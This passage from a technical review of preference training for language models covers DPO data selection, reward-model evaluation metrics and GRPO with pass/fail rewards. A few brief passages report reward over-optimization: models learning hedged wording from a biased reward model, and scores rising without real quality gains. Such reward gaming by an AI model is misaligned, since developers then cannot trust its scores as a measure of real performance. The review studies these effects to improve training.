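Of the three runs, the one that produced the best student also lowered the probability of the chosen programs the most. Across all the sources, the size of this drop had almost no correlation with the performance gain. With the 3B model's errors, a DPO variant that rebalances the two gradients raised the share of pairs in which the chosen program kept its probability while the rejected one lost some, from 12.5% to 18.6%. But the student's success rate with its single most likely program stayed at 64.3%.

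A drop in the chosen program's probability is therefore a poor measure of damage by itself. It matters more where the lost probability goes, and a good program usually has many equally good variants that can gain it. The small learned margin in the first row suggests a simpler problem, that DPO had trouble separating near misses from the chosen programs at all.

### Pairs that are too hard for the model

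Gao and colleagues measured that difficulty directly. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half, and calculated its DPO loss on each pair in the other half, which is the pair's validation loss. A high validation loss means that learning from other pairs did not help the model prefer the right response. They repeated the split three times and averaged the results.

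In 40 training runs, four models learned to separate 300 test pairs in much the same order, whatever part of the data they had trained on. Validation loss closely matched that order, with correlations of about 0.93.

Training on the hardest pairs lowered the win rate on two datasets and with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the benefit of sorting the data from easy to hard came from leaving out the hard pairs, since training on the easy pairs in random order did about as well. Selective DPO, which keeps the easier half of UltraFeedback, raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%.

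Wrong labels could explain the decline. To test this, the researchers reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller, carefully filtered dataset. The decline remained, and they concluded that label errors are not the main cause. The test rules out that most of those labels were wrong, but they could still have been close to random. If 50% are correct, 50% are still correct after reversal, and the model learns nothing reliable from either version. Pairs whose responses are close in quality would produce this result.

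Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, trained on the same data, provide better evidence that difficulty depends on the model. The best share of pairs to keep, counting from the easiest, rose from 64% for the 3B model to 81% for the 14B model. These figures are approximate because they are the peaks of curves fitted to scattered results from ten runs per model. If the hardest pairs were just mislabelled, a larger model should not have gained from including more of them. A 3B model's ranking of the pairs by difficulty was also less useful for training a 7B model than the 7B model's own ranking.

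A pair may have a high validation loss because the rejected response is subtly wrong, because the labeller had unusual taste, or because the pair needs knowledge that the model lacks, so a high loss alone does not identify near misses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, which complicates any comparison of win rates.

### Imitating the better response in a close pair

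Discarding close pairs may waste good chosen responses. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began by confirming that close pairs make poor DPO data. They drew 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three ranges of rating gap, and the win rate after DPO fell as the gap narrowed.

The MixDPO method first runs DPO on pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps. It then trains the model to imitate the chosen responses in the remaining 7,387 pairs, ignoring the rejected ones. Imitation raises the chosen response's probability directly, so a similar rejected response can't lower it.

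| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 but lower than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard. In a separate comparison, imitating the chosen responses in close pairs gave a higher length-controlled win rate than dropping those pairs. Pang and colleagues suggest that the imitation stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce long answers. That effect could explain part of the gain even if close pairs have no special value. Imitating 7,387 chosen responses from wide-gap pairs instead would help separate the two explanations.

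The results are also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 sends about 18,700 pairs to imitation and lowers the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, which is below ordinary DPO. At 1.5 the rate is 3.8%, about where the model started. Imitation is a reasonable use for the closest tenth of the data, but it should not replace comparisons for a larger share.

The Selective DPO row is a reason for caution about the earlier result. Using a newer judge, Pang and colleagues found that Selective DPO produced a large gain in the uncorrected win rate but no gain after correcting for length. Filtering out hard pairs may therefore have helped partly by producing long answers, which judges tend to score higher.

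### Ranking a list and writing a response

An experiment on recommendation found almost the opposite of the result from code. In *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick a user's next item from a list of 21. They used a version of DPO, with the true next item as chosen and 15 other items as rejected. Only about 6% of the rejected items were hard, meaning the model gave them at least as high a probability as the true one. The easy items dominated the gradient, and the share of hard ones rose to 7.6% during training even as the loss fell.

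Hu and colleagues then trained only on the hard items in each list, meaning those the model rated above the true item or, if there were none, the group with the highest likelihoods. On music data, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 66.6%. Their method also adjusts β for each item, but it reached only 58.8% without the selection of hard items.

Both this system and the code students were language models trained with a DPO-style loss, so neither the architecture nor the loss explains why rejected responses that the model found likely helped in one case and hurt in the other. The difference more plausibly comes from what each model does after training. A ranking model only orders the candidates it is given. If training lowers the scores of both the right item and a near miss, their order can still improve, and no item from outside the list can replace them. A model that writes responses isn't limited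 to a list, so displacement can shift probability to text that was never part of any comparison.

Ranking tests also favor training on near misses more than writing tests do. Blair and colleagues made their hard test cases with the same rewriting method as their training examples, and the gain was more than 30 points on those cases but about 3 on real votes and ratings. For a model that writes responses, a particular near miss matters only if the model is likely to produce it, and a model whose responses are mostly bad has more common mistakes that training needs to correct first.

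False negatives matter less in the recommendation test as well. The test counts every item other than the user's next choice as wrong, even one the user would have enjoyed, so a model's score doesn't drop if it learns to reject such items. Readers of a generated answer, however, would notice if training had suppressed a good alternative. For a mostly bad pool, this evidence favours using near misses to train the reward model that selects responses before using them in DPO, although none of these studies trained both kinds of model on the same pairs.

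## How well reward models rank the best responses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. In a pool of mostly bad responses, nearly all the pairs contain a bad one, so accuracy depends little on how the model ranks the best responses. Best-of-n depends only on which response the model ranks first. The table shows how far pairwise accuracy and best-of-n performance can diverge for four invented scorers on the eight-response pool. The good responses in this pool are worth 2.5 and 2.0, and the bad ones range from −2.0 to −2.5.

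| Scorer | Accuracy over all 28 pairs | Average reward of its top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Separates good from bad, guesses within each group | 71% | 2.25 |
| Also orders the two good responses correctly | 73% | 2.5 |
| Orders everything correctly but swaps the two good responses | 96% | 2.0 |
| Orders everything correctly but puts the worst response first | 75% | −2.5 |

The scorer that guesses within groups gets all 12 good-against-bad pairs right and, on average, half of the other 16, for a total of 20 out of 28, or 71%. It is right only 50% of the time on the pair that decides the winner, the two good responses. If it learned to order that pair, it would always choose the best response, but its accuracy would rise by less than two percentage points. The scorer with 75% accuracy always returns the worst response in the pool.

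### Best-of-n reads only the highest scores

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a known formula to show which part of a reward model's ranking matters for best-of-n. Let u be a response's position among the model's scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that position. A response at position u wins if the other N − 1 samples score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N samples could be the winner. The average quality of the selected response is therefore

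V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

When best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of 8 responses, half of its picks come from the top 8% of scores. With 64 responses, half come from about the top 1%. Best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if, somewhere in the score range, responses with higher scores are worse on average.

How well a reward model ranks the best responses depends on its errors. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, and true rewards have an upper limit. A very high score could belong to an excellent response with a large error or to an ordinary one with a slightly larger error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the larger error is so much rarer that a very high score is good evidence of an excellent response. If the errors have heavy tails, with extreme values relatively common, the larger error is hardly rarer. The highest scores are then almost no evidence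 of quality, and with enough samples, best-of-n (choosing the highest-scoring of n responses) does no better than picking at random. If errors are largest on bad responses, best-of-n can do worse than random even when the errors follow a bell curve.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. With the Eurus-RM-7B reward model, success peaked at two samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With InternLM2-7B, selecting from 32 samples was 17.1 points worse than taking a single sample.

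Overall ranking accuracy was almost as good as the quality of the top scores at predicting where limiting the number of samples would help. The researchers used half of the data to make the predictions and the other half to check them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the quality of the top scores reached 0.983 and those from overall ranking accuracy reached 0.972, a difference that could be due to chance. Reward models that ranked the top-scoring responses badly usually ranked poorly overall. However, the tasks had only right and wrong answers, so this result doesn't show that overall accuracy predicts how well a reward model separates the best responses from good ones.

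### What an average error rate can guarantee

Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly except that it puts the worst 1% at the very top. Its pairwise accuracy is 98%. Best-of-8 sampling returns one of those responses about 8% of the time, and best-of-64 returns one 47% of the time.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) turns this effect into a general bound. Suppose the reward model and the true reward disagree on a share ε of random pairs. Best-of-N can make any response at most N times as likely as it was under the original model, so it can magnify the harm from these disagreements by at most a factor of N. Its win rate falls short of a better policy's by at most N · ε plus a second term, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The second term measures how much of the better policy's probability lies on responses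 that the original model seldom produces, and it shrinks as N grows. For a reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy, the bound gives no useful guarantee beyond about ten samples.

They also prove that, if N is well chosen, no other way of using the same samples and scores can do better by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. If N might be too large, they suggest sampling N responses, keeping the top N/M by score and returning one of these at random. With M = 8 in the example above, this rule returns a terrible response about 8% of the time, however many samples the developer draws. But it makes no use of any correct ordering within the top eighth.

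These results are about win rate, which is how often a response beats a random one from the original model, regardless of the margin. If the model produces the eight responses in our pool equally often and the better response always wins, the best response has a win rate of 94%, the other good one 81%, and the best of the bad ones 69%. Win rate drops by the same amount each time, although quality drops by 0.5 and then by 4.0. Earlier work that measured expected reward found best-of-n suboptimal, so the conclusion depends on which measure the developer cares about.

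### Why errors at the top matter in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also concentrates on high scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the same solution that DPO uses, in which training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β). They measure true quality by a response's percentile under the original model, written as a fraction, and assume that the reward model's scores are spread evenly over the same range. The final win rate against the original model is then

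∫₀¹ t(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du,

where t(u) is the true percentile of the response whose score is u. With β at 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. The reward model's mistakes don't affect how far the model drifts from its starting point, so every reward model can be compared at the same drift.

The table applies the formula to two kinds of mistake. Its second column gives the number of samples at which best-of-n would drift equally far from the original model.

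| β | Equivalent best-of-n | Perfect scores | Top 10% in reverse order | Bottom 90% in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 64.2% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 95.0% | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| 0.02 | 49 | 98.0% | 91.9% | 97.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide reinforcement learning. The table supports this for strong optimization. At β = 0.02, reversing the top tenth of the ranking lowers performance by 6 points, while reversing the rest lowers it by less than 1. Under mild optimization, the lower ranks still matter a lot because the model still produces many of those responses. A developer with a weak model may therefore need a reward model that separates bad responses from mediocre ones at the start of training and good from best later.

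### Refining rubrics with great responses

A reward model needs examples of great responses to learn how to rank the best ones, but a weak model rarely produces them. A stronger model can supply them, though an ordinary reward model may then learn to recognize the stronger model's style. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 such responses did not make a Bradley-Terry reward model better at guiding training.

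The researchers instead used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a single prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. GPT-4.1 wrote each rubric, then compared two responses and added criteria to tell them apart. The researchers took "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used several pairs, GPT-4.1 compared the two highest-scoring responses under the current rubric in each round.

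The rubrics were tested by comparing the scores they produced with GPT-4.1's own preferences. The high-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the low-reward pairs from its weaker base model. The base model was then trained by reinforcement learning, and its win rate against Qwen3-8B was measured on general prompts.

| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs | Win rate after training |
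|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% |
| Four great pairs, varied sources | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% |

Refining rubrics with four great pairs raised accuracy by 8.9 points on high-reward pairs and by 2.7 on low-reward ones. Comparing one good pair with one great pair is more informative because the number of refinements is the same. The good pair helped more with low-reward responses, while the great pair helped more with high-reward ones and led to a better model. In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, rubrics refined with varied great responses also delayed the point at which higher scores stopped meaning better answers.

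The researchers counted every tie as an error, and two good responses often meet the same criteria, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't mean that a rubric ranked good responses worse than guessing would. If 30% of the high-reward pairs were tied, for example, a rubric with 40.3% accuracy would be right on 58% of the rest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from breaking ties. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences and judged the final models, so the experiment measures how well the rubrics captured one judge's preferences. High-reward accuracy also doesn't fully determine how well the trained model performs. In the last two rows of the table, the rubric that produced the best model had slightly lower high-reward accuracy than the other.

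### When there is no best response

Breaking a tie between responses helps only if one is better. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how reward models scored answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One of them, Skywork V1, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles. It gave −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, slightly less than it gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year. Djokovic and Farah are equally correct answers, so the 18-point difference between them is an error.

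Viswanathan and colleagues replace pairwise accuracy with two measures, each using a tolerance within which scores count as equal:

- Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response scores higher than a worse one by more than the tolerance.
- Specificity is the chance that two equally good responses have scores within the tolerance.

A reward model's discriminative ability is lower when it misses real differences in quality, and its specificity is lower when it distinguishes between equally good responses. On a set of questions with several correct answers, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 99% but a specificity of 42%. Three other popular reward models had discriminative abilities of 93% to 98% and specificities of 35% to 45%. Most benchmarks wouldn't reveal the low specificity, because they contain only pairs in which one response is supposed to be better.

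False distinctions between the top responses do no harm in best-of-n, which returns an equally good response whichever one it picks. In reinforcement learning, they act as a training signal. Algorithms such as GRPO sample a group of responses to each prompt and reward each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of scores. If every response in the group is equally good, the whole signal is noise, and dividing by the spread magnifies tiny differences. When the noise follows a pattern, the language model can learn that pattern. In one experiment, a fifth of the reward model's training pairs favoured hedged wording over equally correct, confident wording. The language model trained on its scores filled its answers with "possibly" and became worse at following instructions.

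The proposed remedy groups responses whose scores are probably close together and gives every response in a group the same whole-number reward. To estimate how uncertain the scores are, it scores each response several times while randomly switching off a small part of the reward model. For Skywork V1, this raised specificity from 42% to 53% and lowered discriminative ability from 99% to 97%. For another model, GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79%, but discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%, so grouping can also erase real differences between responses.

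### Telling a missing distinction from a false one

A developer can't tell from the scores alone whether two top responses should be tied. If the answers can be checked, as with the Wimbledon question, checking them is enough. Otherwise the developer needs repeated labels from independent judges, and many of them if the pair is close. An even split suggests a tie, but it can also come from two groups of judges with opposite tastes. In that case the responses are equal on average, but each reader still prefers one.

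Rubrics make it easier to check whether one response is really better than another, because each new criterion gives a reason for the preference. One refined medical rubric required an answer to say that the patient needed urgent imaging, which separated two great responses that had been tied. A doctor can confirm that this requirement matters. By contrast, no sensible criterion would make "Djokovic" a more correct answer than "Farah".

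Repeating the scoring with small random changes to the reward model costs less than asking judges, but it only identifies unstable differences. It would miss a consistent bias toward hedged answers, because that bias would appear in every repeat. A more direct test is to merge the scores, train on the result and see whether the model gets worse. Viswanathan and colleagues did this with four reward models, three tests and two settings of the drift penalty. Merging improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. Those 14 include one in which a failed run lowered the average on a mathematics test from 51.6% to 33.4%.

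All three tests used problems with checkable answers or instructions, so they can show that merging scores does little harm to correctness, but they would not detect a lost distinction between a good essay and an excellent one. The evidence for merging scores is therefore compatible with the evidence for refining rubrics. Developers should look for more distinctions where outside judges can see a difference, and remove those that appear only in the reward model's scores.

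### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a language model slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low reward variance. Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the model being trained. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time about tenfold. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, whatever the variance.

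Accuracy at the top of the ranking also matters because a scorer that can't tell good responses apart gives less training signal as the model improves. Suppose a scorer gives every good response 1 and every bad one 0. If a quarter of the model's responses are good, the variance of the scores is 0.19. Once 99% are good, it is 0.01, and the model can learn almost nothing more from the scorer, even if some good responses are much better than others.

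Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with each of six reward models, scaled to make their variances comparable. They used a separate, stronger reward model as the true reward. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the language model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. Combining variance and accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94.

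The negative correlation makes accuracy seem less important than it is. One of the six reward models was a copy of the true reward with its scores squeezed together, so it had perfect accuracy and very low variance by design. The other five ranked in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the language model's own responses, so the experiment can't separate the two effects among them. Better evidence comes from training on the true reward itself, which was perfectly accurate but had lower variance than all five. In the first couple of passes, at least one of the five raised the true reward faster. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

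Viswanathan and colleagues object that the source of the variance matters more than its size. Scoring good responses above bad ones helps training, but scoring equally good responses differently adds variance and misleads the model being trained. A result from Razin and colleagues fits this objection. Of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

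### Benchmarks that ask for the best of four

Reward models that scored higher on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs of responses, did not reliably produce better models when used for training. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the correlation between RewardBench score and the trained model's performance had become negative among top reward models. *RewardBench 2* instead uses one correct response and three incorrect ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. The best reward model in the paper scored 84.1%.

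Its developers compared these scores with results from actual best-of-16 selection, using 113 reward models on seven tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, and most of the tasks had checkable answers. The scores were much more weakly linked to reinforcement learning results. In 17 training runs with PPO, a standard algorithm, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different origins, even if the reward model had a top score.

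Later benchmarks also report much lower accuracy when reward models pick the best of four responses than when they compare pairs. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each ask for a particular style and tested whether reward models preferred the one response out of four that matched it. The model with the best pairwise accuracy, 70.0%, picked the right response only 49.2% of the time. Choosing from four responses is harder than choosing from two, so this drop doesn't by itself show that reward models are especially weak at ranking the best responses. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow bell curves of equal width, 70% accuracy on pairs implies about 47% when choosing from four.

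Reward models with similar pairwise accuracy can differ in how often they pick the best response. On a video benchmark in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), two models had pairwise accuracies of 68.4% and 67.0%, but picked the best response 44.8% and 36.6% of the time. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), however, pairwise and best-of-four accuracy ranked three ways of training a reward model in the same order on each of three training datasets. For personal preferences, the most predictive of three benchmarks in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

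Asking for the best of four responses also doesn't necessarily test how well a reward model ranks the best ones. When three of the four are wrong, the scorer from the start of this section, which separates good from bad and guesses within each group, would get every question right. To show that it can't rank good responses, a benchmark would need questions with several correct responses of different quality, and enough independent labels to establish which is best.

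## Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning when most samples fail

When a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics and coding problems, nobody has to judge which of two responses is better. The checker marks each sample as a success or a failure, and training uses the marks directly. Two wrong answers get the same mark, as do two correct ones, so training no longer involves good-against-good comparisons or the bad-against-bad comparisons that fill many preference datasets. The remaining question is what to do with the failures, which make up most of the samples when the model is weak.

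### Training on successes alone

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the correct samples and trains the model to imitate them. Its loss is

−Σ log π(a | x),

where the sum runs over every correct response a to every prompt x. Failures don't appear in it. They use up computation, and a prompt whose samples all fail drops out of training.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared this method with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO by training two models on mathematics problems, with four samples per prompt. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a success-only method with the same safeguards against large updates as GRPO averaged 56.1% accuracy on three tests, and GRPO averaged 56.3%. With a smaller Llama model, the scores were 27.6% and 28.4%, respectively.

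The success-only method learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, as the model's answers became less varied and it stopped finding new solutions. Including failures in GRPO's updates seems to slow this loss of variety. Changing the update limits kept the Llama model's answers more varied and also improved the success-only method late in training, which supports their explanation.

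### Group-relative advantages

GRPO gives each response an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one of eight samples succeeds, and success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.875/0.33 = +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure.

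| Successes in eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Success-failure pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 7 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 12 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 16 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the update from a group of K responses with m successes is √(m(K − m)) times the difference between the average success gradient and the average failure gradient. The update therefore grows with the square root of the number of success-failure pairs, m(K − m), and is zero when there are no successes. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 doesn't change this, because subtracting the mean removes the difference.

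If a checker passed only the two good responses in the eight-response pool from the first section, both would get an advantage of +1.73, although one is worth 2.5 and the other 2.0.

### How far the analogy with comparisons goes

If a model solves a prompt with probability p, the variance of its pass/fail score is p(1 − p). The Fisher information in a comparison has the same form, and both peak at 50%. In a group of eight samples, the chance of at least one success and one failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 99% when the success rate is 50%. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that this chance is at least 83.2% for success rates between 20% and 80%. When the success rate is 5%, about 66% of groups contain no success, and when it is 1%, about 92% contain none.

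In a comparison, the randomness in p comes from the judge, so asking again about the same two responses gives new information. A checker always gives the same response the same result, so the randomness comes from the model's sampling, and only new samples help. Training also changes p, so a prompt with p near 50% may become too easy later in training.

A more important difference is that the outcome of a comparison can be completely uncertain even when both responses are bad, whereas a group with both passes and failures always contains a response that passed the check. Uncertainty is therefore a safer guide for choosing prompts with checkable answers than for choosing preference pairs, though a flawed checker can still pass bad answers.

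### Dropping groups that fail entirely

Reinforce, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, multiplies each response's gradient by its raw reward. With rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, it lowers the probability of every response in a group where all of them fail. Xiong and colleagues used this to test how much harm such groups do. Their variant, Reinforce-Rej, discards any prompt whose samples all fail or all succeed, and keeps the raw rewards for the rest.

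| Method | Treatment of failures | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only, with update limits | Ignores them | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Pushes all of them down | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Pushes them down in mixed groups only | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | Pushes them down relative to the group | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain Reinforce did worse than training only on correct responses, but removing prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong closed its gap with GRPO. In separate runs on the Llama model, removing only the all-wrong prompts gave most of the improvement in training reward. Removing only the all-correct prompts had little effect, as did dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce is that it discards prompts whose responses are all wrong.

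One result in the same paper doesn't fully fit this explanation. Subtracting the group mean also gives every all-wrong group a weight of zero, but the variant that only subtracted the mean had no better reward than plain Reinforce and drifted further from the starting model. The experiment is good evidence that lowering the probability of responses in all-wrong groups does harm, but weaker evidence that removing those groups' effect is enough by itself.

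GRPO already ignores uniform groups, but they still take up space in the batch. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that all 16 responses were wrong in nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and keeps generating until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

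Getting mixed groups requires generating extra samples. At a 5% success rate, a developer needs about three groups of eight, or 24 samples, to get one mixed group. At 1%, it takes about 13 groups, or 104 samples. Yu and colleagues report that training still converged sooner, because a few very long responses took up most of the generation time, so the extra samples hardly delayed each step.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, including those in discarded groups. With that budget, dynamic sampling lowered the accuracy of small Qwen3 models by 1.8 points. The two results are compatible because dynamic sampling gets more out of each update, but whether it helps overall depends on whether generation or updating is the bottleneck.

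### Choosing prompts by their success rate

A developer can avoid this waste by predicting, before generating anything, which prompts will give mixed groups. Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate prompts at each step and used the model's internal representation of each prompt to predict its success rate. They trained on the six prompts with predicted rates closest to 50%, plus two chosen at random. For the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, over more than 50 random seeds each. Four other models showed no significant gain from the same pool of problems.

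The filter helped in four of the five settings where the model was likely to fail on the candidate prompts more often than not, and in none of the other seven. When most candidate prompts are too hard, choosing those with success rates near 50% moves training toward easier prompts. When Singh and colleagues aimed the filter at a 25% success rate instead, the gain disappeared on both models. The data don't support the usual explanation that the filter helps by supplying more mixed groups, because the share of mixed groups rose by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the standard learning rate, including those where accuracy didn't improve.

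The filter mostly helps early in training. Its lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when the budget doubled. On one model, doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO produced about the same gain as the filter.

Many developers filter prompts once, before training. *VeriGraph* (2026) sampled eight responses per prompt and kept prompts with one to six successes (a measured success rate between 0.1 and 0.8). A prompt with a true success rate of 5% would fail that test about two times in three, so the filter discards many prompts that the model can sometimes solve. The filter's results can also go out of date as the model changes during training. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) used a wider band, from 1/16 to 15/16, and filtered the remaining data again with intermediate versions of the model.

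There is little evidence for any particular band of pass rates. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared three bands on tasks graded with rubrics. Prompts with pass rates of 20–50% gave the best scores on two chat tests, and those with pass rates of 40–60% gave the best score on a legal test. The hardest band, 10–30%, did worst overall, but it contained 3,500 examples, while the others had about 8,000.

### Selecting answers and building pairs

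Developers can also turn scored samples into DPO pairs, and it is tempting to reuse whatever score picks the best answers. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, found that this can go wrong. Their model wrote engine designs that had to be feasible, meaning printable and within the size limits, and also close to a target mass. One learned score estimated feasibility and another closeness to the target, and the ranking rule was

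w · (feasibility score) + (mass score).

The best weight on validation data for picking one design out of 16 was w = 0.005. They then built 4,000 pairs under each of several rules, taking the four highest-ranked designs as chosen and the four lowest as rejected. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set. The "hard gate" in the table ranks designs by mass but puts any that are probably infeasible at the bottom. The last column shows how often a common selection rule then found, among 16 samples, a design that met both conditions.

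| Ranking rule | Feasibility advantage of chosen designs | Mass advantage of chosen designs | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 57.1% |
| w = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 77.0% |
| w = 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 59.6% |
| Hard gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 75.8% |

Selection uses only the top-ranked design, but the preference pairs also depend on which designs rank last. With w = 0.005, the rejected designs missed the target mass by a wide margin but were nearly as feasible as the chosen ones, so the model learned little about feasibility from these pairs. The rule with w = 0.1 worked as well as the hard gate, although the two shared only 15% of their pairs, apparently because the rejected designs failed on both mass and feasibility.

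This doesn't happen on every task. On school mathematics problems, pairs from a simple sum of scores and from a hard gate produced almost equally good models. In a preregistered test on programs for processing heart recordings, the best weight for selection also built good pairs, within 0.7 percentage points of the gate for all three models. A rule designed to balance the two kinds of failure didn't match the gate on any model and was clearly worse on one. The study shows that a good selector can build bad pairs, but it doesn't provide a reliable formula for avoiding them.

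### What a failure is worth

Pushing down a model's own wrong answers moves it, on average, in the same direction as pushing up its right ones, as the section on near misses explained. How far it moves depends on the success rate p. If g₊ is the average gradient of log-probability over the correct responses to a prompt and g₋ the average over the wrong ones, then p · g₊ + (1 − p) · g₋ = 0, which gives

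−g₋ = p/(1 − p) · g₊.

At a success rate of 50%, a failure contributes as much to the average update as a success. At 95% it contributes 19 times as much, and at 5% only 1/19 as much. Eight failures on a prompt with a 5% success rate therefore contribute 42% as much as one success, but they add the random variation of eight samples. If the model can never solve the prompt, only the random variation is left. This may be why all-wrong groups did so much harm under plain Reinforce.

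Some methods still try to learn from groups in which every response is wrong. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary top-scoring response when calculating advantages. With eight failures and one imaginary success, each failure gets an advantage of about −0.35 instead of zero. Including these groups raised a combined score over different numbers of attempts from 30.5 to 31.3 on AIME 2025 and from 84.4 to 86.1 on another competition set. These gains are small, and most of the method's improvement over GRPO came from its other changes.

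The text of a failed response can be more useful than its reward. In one group of eight failures described in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), four responses ran out of space without running any code, and three chose a wrong algorithm. GRPO gets no training signal from that group because the rewards are equal, but a model that reads the responses can identify both mistakes. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) tested a system that includes such a model. Removing groups with equal rewards lowered the system's average score by 0.5 points, but this was a single run, and one category of questions improved.

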